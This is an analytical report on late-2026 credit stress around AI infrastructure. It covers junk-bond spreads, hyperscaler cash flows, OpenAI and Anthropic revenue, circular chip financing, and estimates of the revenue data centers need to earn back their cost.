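The clearest sign of stress in the bond market was the gap between spreads on CCC-rated bonds and those on junk bonds overall. The average spread on CCC-rated bonds had risen from 9.04 percentage points in early May to 12.67 on October 13, compared with an average of 3.16 for all junk bonds. Spreads on better-rated junk bonds had moved much less since May, according to MarketWatch.

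Investors treated borrowers more unevenly than the average spread suggests. If CCC bonds make up a tenth of the junk market, they contribute about 1.27 points of the 3.16-point average, and the other nine-tenths have an average spread of about 2.1 points. The rise in CCC spreads since May would then have added 0.36 points to the average.

The formula that turned CoreWeave's CDS price into default odds also gives a rough default rate for these spreads. If creditors recover 40% of their money, a spread of 12.67 points covers the losses from a default rate of about 21% a year, up from 15% in early May. The average junk-bond spread covers a rate of about 5%. Part of each spread compensates investors for taking risk, so expected default rates were lower, but the gap between these bonds and average junk bonds was still very large.

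This suggests that the trouble was confined to the weakest companies. If investors had expected a recession, or a market in which nobody could borrow, they would have sold the better junk bonds too, because their issuers also need customers and eventually have to refinance. Investors seem to have been separating companies that could survive high interest rates from those that might not.

CCC spreads are an imperfect measure of AI debt, however. S&P rated CoreWeave in the B category, so its bonds were probably not among the CCC bonds. Much of the increase presumably came from weak companies in other industries struggling with higher rates.

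Prices of data-center debt are more direct evidence. The average junk bond issued for data centers fell from about 101 cents on the dollar in June to about 95, according to 鲍 in *“股债双杀”的CoreWeave*. Bonds linked to the developers Tract Capital Management and Prime Data Centers and to the former bitcoin miner Cipher Digital fell to their lowest prices since they were sold. On Thursday JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs had to improve the terms of a $5 billion loan for Volta Infrastructure, an AI cloud start-up. The loan's final yield was above 11%, matching the highest so far for AI infrastructure.

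The sell-off partly spread to the rest of the junk-bond market. The average yield on junk bonds reached 8.41% on Wednesday, close to an 18-month high, and the average spread was the widest since March. But investment-grade spreads were still near the low end of their five-year range on Friday, Wallstreetcn reported.

Lenders also became more cautious about strong AI companies, though they still lent cheaply to strong borrowers in general. The cost of insuring Oracle's and Meta's debt rose along with CoreWeave's, according to 虎嗅网's *债市破裂，CDS飙升，美股AI的第一张骨牌要倒了？* (2026). By October 23, *신용 스프레드와 CDS만 쳐다본다…방어주로 탈주극* (권, 2026) described the credit shock as having spread from neoclouds to the hyperscalers.

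The low spreads in October show that most lenders weren't worried, but they may have been complacent. Tim Holland, the chief investment officer of Orion Advisor Solutions, told MarketWatch that investors in junk bonds still weren't earning enough for the risk they took.

### Assets outside AI

Most assets with little connection to AI held up that week. Regional banks such as M&T and Citizens Financial reported strong results, and financial shares were among the few that did well on Friday. Investors who expected heavy losses on loans would probably have sold bank shares. Apple, which has been more cautious about AI than other big technology companies, gained 0.4% on Friday.

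Bitcoin fell to $80,154 on Thursday, a level it had last reached on September 20, according to EconoTimes' *KOSPI’s Week-to-Date Loss Reaches 15.5%* (2026). It was already below $82,000 after Wednesday's inflation report, so the drop was small for an asset that often moves several percent in a day. Oil's rise is little evidence about AI either way. An AI slowdown should reduce demand for energy, but the threat to supplies from the Middle East was large enough to outweigh any such effect.

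### A contained repricing or an early warning?

Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management, thought investors were reading too much into CoreWeave. He called its unsecured debt "the riskier of the riskier AI buildout play" and pointed out that results from chip suppliers such as TSMC still showed strong demand. Ma (2026) reported in *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* that investors had also treated many earlier scares as the start of a bust, but the market had then reached new highs.

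Past false alarms are a good reason not to panic at each new one, but they are weak evidence about this one. Earlier scares such as the DeepSeek shock of 2025 were about whether AI needed so many chips, while this one was about whether companies could borrow the money to buy them. Greenhaus himself doubted that AI companies could keep financing themselves indefinitely as rates rose, and did not know how much higher rates would have to go to cause serious financial trouble.

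The pattern seen in October can lead to wider credit trouble. The weakest companies are the first to lose the ability to refinance their debt at a rate they can afford. "That's how problems start," David Royal of Thrivent said of AI companies facing 15% yields. When some of these companies default, their lenders have less money and are less willing to take risks, so the next-weakest companies have to pay higher interest rates. The higher rates may make companies risky even if they were healthy before.

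The amount of debt still to be sold makes this more plausible. Companies sold $106 billion of project-finance bonds in the United States in 2026 through mid-October, up from $37 billion in all of 2025, and much of the money went to data centers. Goldman Sachs estimated that worldwide sales could exceed $300 billion in 2027. John Yovanovic of MetLife Investment Management said the problem was this coming supply, not any change in borrowers' health over the past year. If he is right, yields on AI debt could keep rising without any large borrower defaulting.

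A 12.67-point spread on CCC bonds could mean either that the trouble is contained or that October was an early warning. The most useful later data for telling which are the spreads on better junk bonds and on investment-grade bonds from companies outside AI. These should stay low if the trouble is contained, even if some weak companies default. If October was an early warning, they should rise as lenders pull back from borrowers whose own businesses haven't changed.

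Within AI, the later evidence favors the early warning. Insurance on Oracle's debt cost almost 50% more in early December than before the sell-off, and even CoreWeave's loans backed by Meta's payments had become more expensive. *The stock market faces a worrying scenario* (Brady, 2026) reports that the sell-off had also reached Caterpillar, whose shares fell about 28% in the month to November 20. Caterpillar is best known for construction machinery, but much of its growth now comes from data centers, so its fall is not good evidence of trouble in unrelated industries.

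Treasuries became a less reliable refuge as the losses grew. On October 30, when the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.9%, the 10-year yield dropped to about 4.93%, as the rehearsal argument predicts. Waters (2026) noted in *The AI Collapse Is Here* that gold lost 3.3% the same day. Bitcoin was trading near $76,800, though a record cryptocurrency theft had also hurt its price. By November 23, the S&P 500 was more than 11% below its October high and the Nasdaq Composite about 18%, yet the 10-year yield was close to 5%, only about 0.1 percentage points lower than on October 16. "There should be a flight to safety and I don't see it," Bruce K. Lee, founder of Keebeck Wealth Management, told Brady.

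Yields fell much less than they did during the dot-com crash. Inflation was still high, and America's trading partners had bought 60% fewer Treasuries in the first eight months of 2026 than a year earlier. Bank of America's team had recognized in October that inflation or the Fed could make shares and bonds fall together, as they had for most of the year, and that this was the main risk to the trade it recommended. If yields stay near 5% while AI companies weaken, those companies will get little relief when they refinance.

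## Did the company results that followed bear out the fears?

Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Intel reported third-quarter results in late October, which tested some of the predictions investors had just made. Louis Miller of Goldman Sachs thought financing had become investors' main concern and hyperscalers' shares might fall another 15%. Owners of chip shares feared the hyperscalers would slow their orders. Optimists such as Dan Greenhaus of Solus thought demand for AI was still strong and investors were reading too much into CoreWeave.

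### Sales and spending at the four largest cloud companies

The table covers July to September unless it gives another period. Alphabet's figures come mainly from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), and Amazon's from its results release (Amazon, 2026) and *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). Microsoft's come mainly from *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026), and Meta's from *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

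| | Alphabet | Amazon | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $51.4 billion | $75.9 billion | $45.2 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$9.1 billion | −$42.4 billion (12 months to September) | Positive | −$2.1 billion |
| Cloud revenue | $30.7 billion | $46.0 billion | $33.2 billion (Azure) | – |
| Cloud growth from a year earlier | 103% | 39% | 48% | – |
| Planned capital expenditure, 2026 | $195–205 billion | About $220 billion | About $175 billion | $135–145 billion |
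| Plan for 2027 | "Increase significantly" | Significantly more | – | – |

Demand was strong. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had its fastest growth in nearly five years. Microsoft's Azure grew 48%, compared with the roughly 45% the company had forecast in July, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Posts 19% Revenue Growth as Azure Expands 48%* (2026). Together the three cloud businesses took in about $110 billion, roughly 56% more than a year earlier.

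Customers had also signed contracts for years ahead. AWS had a backlog of $578 billion, and Microsoft's commercial backlog rose 73% to $677 billion, according to its *FY27 Q1* results. Microsoft's new commercial bookings fell 12%, but 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) attributes this to an unusually large Azure order a year earlier. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said customers still wanted more capacity than the company had.

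Some of this demand comes from AI developers that depend on investors' money. Herrera reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to spend at least $389.9 billion on computing from several companies, including $44.9 billion at Microsoft by May 2033. Fast cloud growth is therefore good evidence of demand for computing power, but weaker evidence that AI users will eventually pay for it.

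Chipmakers benefited from the same spending. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That would be about 570,000 chips a quarter. Microsoft spent about three-quarters of its capital expenditure on short-lived assets such as memory chips. South Korea's record exports in November, led by chips, are also consistent with chipmakers benefiting.

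Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* that Microsoft's total spending was below its forecast of more than $50 billion. But Hood said some outside suppliers of computing capacity would deliver later than planned, so the spending was delayed rather than cut.

Cloud profits also looked healthy. Google Cloud's operating income rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That raised its operating margin from about 24% to 36%. These margins overstate how profitable the business is, though, because Alphabet has yet to record most of the cost of its new equipment as an expense. Its depreciation rose 49%, to $8.4 billion, while its capital expenditure rose 114%. If the equipment lasts six years on average, the $51.4 billion that Alphabet spent in the third quarter will add about $2.1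 billion to its costs every quarter, and four such quarters of spending would double its depreciation.

### The cash shortfall

The fears about cash were better founded. Alphabet spent 121% of the cash its operations produced, and its free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row. It raised four and a half times the shortfall by selling $28.7 billion of bonds and other notes and $12.4 billion of new shares. It bought back no shares.

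Capital expenditure was only part of the reason Alphabet's free cash flow was negative. Operating income rose 30%, but cash from operations fell 13%, mainly because $17.4 billion went into inventory, unpaid customer bills, taxes and similar items. Inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months, probably because Google has begun to sell complete systems built around its own AI chips. Without the $17.4 billion outflow, free cash flow would have been about $8 billion. Some of that cash should come back as customers pay.

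The gap between Alphabet's capital expenditure and the cash from its operations will probably be much larger in 2027. Anat Ashkenazi, its chief financial officer, told investors only that capital expenditure would "increase significantly" that year (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*). *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) puts the expected total at $300 billion. Alphabet's operations produced about $180 billion of cash in the 12 months to September. Even if that rose by a fifth, the company would need to find about $85 billion elsewhere. Its latest quarterly filing also lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that stretch past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

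Amazon's operations produced $168.3 billion of cash over 12 months, $37.6 billion more than in the previous 12. But its purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion. Jassy said Amazon could afford the plan and expected AWS to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. That would raise AWS's annualized revenue from $184 billion to about $360 billion. Jassy may be right, since AWS's growth has been speeding up, but few businesses of that size have grown so fast.

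Meta's free cash flow fell to minus $2.1 billion from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Its operating income dropped 37%, mainly because of a legal settlement over young people's safety that cost about $10 billion (Meta, 2026). Without that charge, Meta's costs would still have risen about 36%, while its revenue rose 26%.

Net income is a poor guide to how AI affected these companies, because several own stakes in other technology companies. Alphabet's net income fell 24%, largely because of an $8.7 billion loss on its shareholdings. Amazon's fell 2.4% because a $9.5 billion gain on its stake in Anthropic had raised its net income a year earlier.

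### Why did shares fall on strong cloud sales?

Meta reported first, on October 21, and its shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading. The next day they lost nearly 7%, and the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.58% in its worst day since June 5. The News International's *US tech stocks tumble as AI spending jitters spark market sell-off* (2026) linked Meta's fall to its higher spending plan. But Meta had raised only the bottom of its spending range, from $130 billion to $135 billion, which lifted the midpoint by less than 2%. A New Mexico judge had also ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in penalties over a privacy scandal, and oil had climbed to its highest price since May.

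Chipmakers' shares fell too, although a large customer had just promised to spend slightly more. Nvidia lost 4.4%, and Intel and AMD about 8% each. Apple, which has spent much less on AI than its rivals, rose 1.2%. Higher spending should help chipmakers, so investors apparently doubted that chip buyers could sustain it.

Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% to $283.82 on October 29, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Wilkins (2026) reported in *Stock Market Bloodbath Spikes Fears of AI Bubble Bursting* that it was the company's worst day ever and erased more than $500 billion of market value. Investors disliked that quarterly spending had exceeded cash flow, but they were also worried about Google Search, whose revenue growth had slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and 12% in the third.

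Analysts had expected 15%. The difference is only about $1.7 billion of revenue in the quarter, so the fall makes sense only if investors expected the slowdown to continue. They had some reason to, because clicks on ads rose only 8% even though Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) attributed part of the slowdown to Google's "AI mode", which answers questions directly. If AI answers replace searches that used to earn advertising money, AI weakens the business that is supposed to pay for Alphabet's data centers. That worry had played little part in the October sell-off, which was mostly about debt.

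The technology analyst Luke Lango disagreed with the selling. He called Alphabet's investment loss "accounting noise" and said the company had enough customers but trouble paying for the build-out. The cloud figures support his point about customers. But the investment loss explains at most 55 cents of the 89 cents by which earnings per share missed analysts' forecasts.

Microsoft's shares rose in after-hours trading on the day Alphabet reported. Microsoft was the only one of the four with positive free cash flow, and it expected its cash flow to stay positive through its fiscal year to June 2027. The rise fits Miller's view that financing had become investors' main concern, although Microsoft had also beaten forecasts for Azure. Miller's figure of 15% roughly matched Alphabet's combined share-price losses on October 22 and 29.

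On October 30 the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.9%, its worst day since June, and ended its worst month in more than a year. Amazon's shares had dropped 7% after hours the evening before. Besides the cash outflow, investors disliked the company's total sales growth of only 12%. Growth was low partly because Amazon had moved its Prime Day sale into the second quarter in most large countries. Without that change, sales would have grown about four percentage points faster. Amazon forecast fourth-quarter growth of 12–16%, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026).

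Intel's shares fell 29% that Friday, their worst day on record, after the company forecast a long slump in personal computer sales. Lang and Uberti report that the AI boom was hurting computer sales by making memory chips so expensive. Intel's fall is therefore poor evidence that AI demand was weakening.

### November's losses and the partial recovery

AI shares kept falling for much of November, and by the 23rd the Nasdaq Composite was about 18% below its October high. Bad company news contributed. The flash maker Kioxia's cautious forecast hurt memory shares, and CoreWeave's funding plan did not reassure its lenders.

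Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23, less than two weeks later (NPR, 2026, *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*). Oracle said the same day that it had secured the money for its OpenAI contract. South Korea had announced its plan to support share prices the day before. The news may have helped shares recover, but it reassured lenders less, and insurance on CoreWeave's debt reached its record price two days later.

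AI shares were recovering by December 1, when the Nasdaq Composite gained 1.31%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). The biggest gains followed news about customers and partners. AMD rose 8.4% after the robotaxi company Waymo chose its processors, and the chipmaker Cerebras rose 17% after announcing a partnership with Nvidia. None of this made it easier for indebted companies to refinance. Lango thought sellers were "running out of ammunition" because bad headlines had stopped pushing shares to new lows.

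### What caused the fall on December 4?

Three days later the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.37%, and Oracle's shares reached their lowest level in more than three years. Investors had three pieces of bad news: the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI was falling behind its quarterly revenue target; Nvidia was having trouble with its accounts and with Congress; and American employers had unexpectedly cut jobs.

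The order of events suggests that the sell-off started with OpenAI. AP's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports that SoftBank's shares were up 15% early in the Tokyo session and finished down 7% after the report. The Tokyo market closed about seven hours before the American jobs figures came out. Oracle and CoreWeave, which also fell sharply, both depend on OpenAI's payments.

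Nvidia fell 7.8% after the news site Semafor reported that the company would probably miss the deadline for its quarterly filing. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) and AP report that senators had questioned Huang the day before about Nvidia chips smuggled to China and about a relationship with a woman whom US officials have accused of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes the accusation about the woman.

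With an hour of trading left, Nvidia's competitors Broadcom and AMD were down 8.1% and 7.8%, almost exactly as much as Nvidia, so investors were probably worried about more than Nvidia alone. Fear of stricter export rules could have hurt all three, but it doesn't explain SoftBank's fall. Because Nvidia is so large, its troubles probably added to the index's losses, but they probably weren't the main reason AI shares fell.

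The jobs report matters even less here. Employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added in November, although economists had expected a gain of about 90,000. That is bad news for the economy, but more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell. Investors also became less worried about further interest rate increases in 2027, and the 10-year Treasury yield fell from 5.07% to 5.01%. Lower yields normally help companies that have to borrow, and homebuilders' shares rose. Technology shares, however, fell 3.8%, Xinhua reported.

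### Which fears held up?

The results confirmed that the build-out was costing even the richest companies, apart from Microsoft, more cash than they were generating. This doesn't mean that Alphabet or Amazon is in financial danger. Alphabet made $40.6 billion of operating income in the quarter and could close its cash gap by building less, though that would hurt Nvidia and Micron.

The results did not support the fear that customers were losing interest. Cloud sales accelerated at Amazon and Microsoft, and neither Alphabet nor Amazon planned to cut spending in 2027. Gerut reports that analysts expected capital expenditure across the technology industry to rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027. That would be a rise of about 52%, so the slowdown Miller expected by the end of 2027 could still come.

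One quarter's results could not show whether the new data centers will earn back their cost, because many of them have not opened and most of the depreciation is still to come. Strong results at Amazon or Microsoft also could not show whether CoreWeave can refinance its bonds. The hyperscalers' success might even make refinancing harder, since they compete with CoreWeave for customers and, increasingly, for lenders' money.

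## Can AI revenue pay for the debt?

The largest borrowers can almost certainly keep paying their lenders for years, but AI revenue is still far too small to give the build-out as a whole a fair return. Borrowers can pay interest and principal with money from any source, whereas a data center provides a fair return only if it earns back everything it cost, plus what investors could have earned elsewhere at similar risk. Its owners can therefore lose a great deal of money even if every lender is repaid.

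### What $1 trillion of data centers would have to earn

Suppose companies invest $1 trillion, half in chips and other equipment that last five years and half in buildings that last twenty. Investors require a return of 8% a year. The yearly cost is then:

- $100 billion for the equipment ($500 billion over five years)
- $25 billion for the buildings ($500 billion over twenty years)
- $80 billion for the return (8% of $1 trillion)

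The owners need a total of $205 billion a year after paying for power, staff and other running costs. If those costs are half of revenue (a cash margin of 50%), the owners need revenue of $410 billion a year.

This method slightly overstates the revenue needed because it charges 8% on the full trillion every year, even though the owners recover some of their money over time. A level yearly payment, like that on a mortgage, accounts for this. For a sum *P* over *n* years at a return of *r*, the payment is *P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*). That gives $125 billion for the equipment and $51 billion for the buildings, which lowers the revenue needed to about $350 billion. But the even split between equipment and buildings understates the revenue needed. If equipment makes up two-thirds to three-quarters of the cost, as it does in most estimates, the simple method gives $460–485 billion.

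Chip life and the cash margin matter more than either of these choices. The table uses the simple method and the even split, and shows the required yearly revenue in billions of dollars.

| Life of the equipment | Margin of one-third | Margin of 50% | Margin of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 815 | 543 | 388 |
| 5 years | 615 | 410 | 293 |
| 6 years | 565 | 377 | 269 |
| 8 years | 503 | 335 | 239 |

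The highest figure is more than three times the lowest, and nobody yet knows which row or column is right.

Paying lenders takes much less revenue. If the companies borrowed $300 billion of the trillion by selling bonds at 6%, the interest would be $18 billion a year. At a 50% margin, they could pay it out of $36 billion of revenue, less than a tenth of $410 billion. If they also repaid the principal over five years in equal annual payments, they would owe about $71 billion a year, including interest.

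Now suppose AI revenue disappoints, and the data centers bring in $200 billion a year, of which the owners keep $100 billion. Over five years the owners collect $500 billion and pay their lenders the full $356 billion they are owed. That leaves the owners with $144 billion, worn-out chips, and buildings worth perhaps $375 billion. They put in $700 billion of their own money, so they lose about $180 billion.

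The lenders are safe in this example because the owners paid for 70% of the project. Hyperion, a data center for Meta, gives its lenders much less protection. According to 许, the project borrowed $27 billion against assets of about $30 billion, and its expected cash flow is only about 1.15 times its debt payments. A 13% fall in cash flow would leave nothing for the owners, and a slightly larger fall would leave too little to cover the debt payments.

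But Hyperion's cash flow comes from Meta's rent, which doesn't depend directly on what Meta earns from AI. Meta signed five consecutive four-year leases and must either renew them or pay a guarantee covering the building's remaining value. Hyperion's lenders therefore rely mostly on Meta's advertising business.

### How much are AI developers earning?

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Revenue had not grown for two months and was about 20% below the company's target, which implies a target of around $62 billion. The report attributed this partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. Revenue had still grown 50% between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI’s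 Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

Annualized revenue is a loose measure because it can be based on a quarter, a month or a single day. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates its figure. According to Landymore, the company combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. That projection is uncertain because customers who pay by use can cut back at any time.

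Anthropic's numbers are more reliable because the company had to publish accounts before selling shares to the public in November. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo's (2026) report on the filing, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. At that rate, annual revenue would be about $68 billion.

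| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue | About $50 billion (end of November) | About $68 billion (third quarter) |
| Growth, second to third quarter | 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss, latest quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Funds available | $130 billion | $146.6 billion (September 30, including a credit line) |

Anthropic comes much closer to covering its own spending. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the company's free cash flow at about $3.45 billion for the first half of 2026. Its third-quarter operating loss included $2.0 billion in noncash charges for matching employees' donations. The company also spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing capacity, which costs significantly more than capacity it reserves years ahead.

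Anthropic plans to replace that capacity with cheaper long-term contracts. This should raise its profit margin, but it can stop paying for the current capacity and mostly won't be able to cancel the new contracts. By early November it had committed to spend about $895 billion over the next two decades, nearly all of it on computing. Spread evenly, that would be about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of Anthropic's current revenue. The $389.9 billion in Herrera's article presumably covers only some of these deals. Tully examined seven of the contracts, worth $630 billion, and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that amount.

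Anthropic's customers have made no such promises. The company earns most of its revenue by charging for each token (a small chunk of text or other data) that its models process, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warned that this mismatch would squeeze the company's margins if demand slowed. So far, usage has grown instead. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year ago now spend about nine times as much.

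Hyperscalers' AI revenue is harder to estimate. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took in about $110 billion from their cloud businesses in the third quarter, about $40 billion more than a year earlier, but part of the total comes from storing files and running ordinary software. If AI accounts for most of the increase, it has added well over $100 billion a year to cloud revenue. Hyperscalers also use AI chips for their own products, for example to choose which ads to show. They count the resulting income as advertising revenue, so AI revenue figures leave it out.

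### Counting the same dollar twice

Adding OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue to that of the cloud companies counts much of the same money twice. In the second quarter, Anthropic's customers paid it $11.6 billion, and it spent $5.6 billion on computing, mostly at cloud companies and other data-center operators. Counting both amounts as AI revenue gives $17.2 billion, although customers paid only $11.6 billion.

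Customers' payments of $11.6 billion show how much people will spend on AI. The $5.6 billion is a better measure of the money available to repay data-center debt, because Anthropic keeps the rest for staff, research and other expenses.

Some of the money that reaches data centers comes from investors rather than customers. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in its latest quarter on revenue of probably no more than $12.5 billion, so it spent at least twice what it took in, and investors covered the difference. Oracle and CoreWeave can repay lenders with investors' money, but it isn't evidence that the data centers are earning a return.

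### Broadcom's $42 billion of credit

In circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that then buys its products. One of the largest examples involves Anthropic and the chip designer Broadcom. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, cover rent on chips under an agreement Anthropic disclosed before its share sale. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the amount owed instead of being paid in cash.

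The deal works roughly like this:

1. Anthropic uses the chips to run its models and collects fees from its customers.
2. Rent on the chips falls due. Broadcom's credit covers it, so Anthropic keeps its cash and owes Broadcom more.
3. The debt grows by 9% a year. If Anthropic used the full $42 billion at once, it would owe about $54 billion after three years and $65 billion after five.
4. Anthropic eventually has to repay the notes out of customers' fees, or with money from new investors or lenders.

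Broadcom presumably gains sales that Anthropic might otherwise have delayed. The chips do real work for customers, but until Anthropic repays the notes, the sales are weak evidence that AI users will pay for the hardware, because Broadcom lent Anthropic the money. If Anthropic got into financial trouble, Broadcom could lose both a large customer and the money it lent.

That looks unlikely soon. In September, Anthropic had available funds worth more than three times the value of the notes, and it raised another $81 billion in its share sale. The same deal would be much riskier for a chip supplier if the other company had little cash and steady losses.

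Google has a similar arrangement with Anthropic, but its funding would cover a smaller share of the bill. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, and Google has agreed to provide $30 billion, which it can tie to revenue targets. Even if Anthropic spent all $30 billion at Google, it would need to find about three-quarters of the money elsewhere. Revenue targets would limit Google's risk, but Anthropic could lose the funding when its revenue fell short and it needed cash.

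### Estimates of the gap

In 2026, several analysts estimated how much revenue the build-out needs. Their totals range from $2.5 trillion to $6 trillion a year, partly because they cover different places and periods.

| Estimate | Revenue needed | Required return | Revenue expected or possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | $8.5 trillion in total through 2030 | 12% a year | At most $3.6 trillion in total |
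| Columbia Business School | $3.55 trillion a year from US capacity built by 2032 | 10% a year | – |
| Bain | $6 trillion a year by 2031 | – | $1.2–1.8 trillion a year from existing applications |
| Ivezic | $2.5 trillion a year | – | – |

The research firm Gartner published the most pessimistic comparison on October 14, the day CoreWeave's shares crashed. It forecast that companies would invest $7.5 trillion in AI from 2025 through 2030. Data-center owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 to cover that spending and their financing costs and earn 12% (Hong 2026, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*). Gartner expected them to get at most $3.6 trillion, which leaves a gap of at least $4.9 trillion.

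The deadline accounts for much of this gap. A building that opens in 2030 can earn money until 2050, but Gartner counts only what it earns in its first few months. Gartner thought the owners might reach a 12% return as early as the end of 2032. It therefore seems wrong to read the $4.9 trillion as money that investors will lose, although Gartner warned that companies might have to write off more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by 2030.

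Gartner also assumed that no more than 30% of AI revenue would pay for infrastructure, with the rest going to companies that sell software and services. This implies total AI revenue of about $12 trillion over the period. Anthropic spent 48% of its revenue on computing in the second quarter. If that share of all AI revenue went to infrastructure, infrastructure would get $5.8 trillion and the gap would shrink to $2.7 trillion. Anthropic probably isn't typical, though. A company that adds an AI feature to its accounting software spends much less of its revenue on computing.

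**Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh**, an economist at Columbia Business School, based his estimate of the revenue needed on the cost of each data center. His *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) puts the cost of a one-gigawatt campus at about $41 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. By October he expected the United States to add 188 gigawatts by 2032, after allowing for canceled and smaller projects. EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* reports that he assumed a 50% margin and a six-year life for the equipment.

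The simple method from the $1 trillion example gives almost the same result. At $41 billion per gigawatt, 188 gigawatts cost $7.7 trillion. With his assumptions and a twenty-year life for the buildings, the owners need about $3.5 trillion of revenue a year, which is about 30 times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic today.

This is the most useful of the sceptical estimates because readers can see which assumptions change it. The requirement rises to $5.38 trillion with a margin of one-third, and to $5.7 trillion with a three-year equipment life. Van Nieuwerburgh did not forecast what AI would earn or conclude that the boom was a bubble. The requirement would fall if companies built less, as they probably would if sales were clearly too low.

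**Bain**, a consulting firm, put the need at $6 trillion a year by 2031. Existing applications could supply $1.2–1.8 trillion of that, and new products, autonomous systems and robots would have to supply the rest, according to Open Magazine's *AI Needs $6 Trillion in Annual Revenue by 2031*. (One summary on that page calls the $1.2–1.8 trillion "today's" revenue, which is a mistake. It is what today's applications could earn.)

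Bain's $6 trillion total is high partly because it seems to assume that only about a quarter of AI revenue would pay for new infrastructure. The total is four times the expected spending of $1.5 trillion a year given in *AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year* (Udinmwen, 2026). If companies could put half of their AI revenue into infrastructure, they would need $3 trillion in annual revenue, which is still well above what Bain expected from existing applications.

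### The optimists' case

Most of the optimistic estimates come from people valuing individual companies, who start from how fast revenue is growing. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic would need $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030 and a gross margin of 40–50% to be worth $965 billion, its valuation before the share sale. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. PitchBook estimated that Anthropic's margin was about 44% in the second quarter, already within the required range.

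Anthropic would have to grow about 50–60% a year from today's $68 billion to reach that revenue. This no longer looks extraordinary for a company that grew 47% in one quarter, although growth had slowed from 144% the quarter before. Anthropic sold its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and by December 4 they had risen 45%, valuing the company at about $2.2 trillion. If the required revenue rose in proportion, shareholders were counting on roughly $800 billion to $1 trillion in 2030.

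That would still not pay for the whole build-out. If Anthropic had $1 trillion in revenue and spent 48% of it on computing, data-center owners would get about $480 billion. If every $1 trillion invested requires $410 billion of revenue, this would support about $1.2 trillion of data centers, slightly more than the $1 trillion a year that Gartner expected AI providers to spend in 2026 alone. For the optimists to be right, several companies would have to succeed on this scale, or a great deal of AI revenue would have to come from elsewhere.

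Andy Jassy's forecast for Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers better support. AWS's annual revenue would grow by about $176 billion by the end of 2028, which by the same rule would justify about $430 billion of investment. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027, but part of that is for warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. If Jassy is right, AWS could come close to earning an 8% return on what it builds in those two years. It would need further growth to justify what it builds in 2028.

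### How long will the chips earn money?

A chip's useful life ends when customers will no longer pay enough to cover the cost of running it, even if it still works perfectly. How soon that happens depends on how quickly newer chips make computing cheaper.

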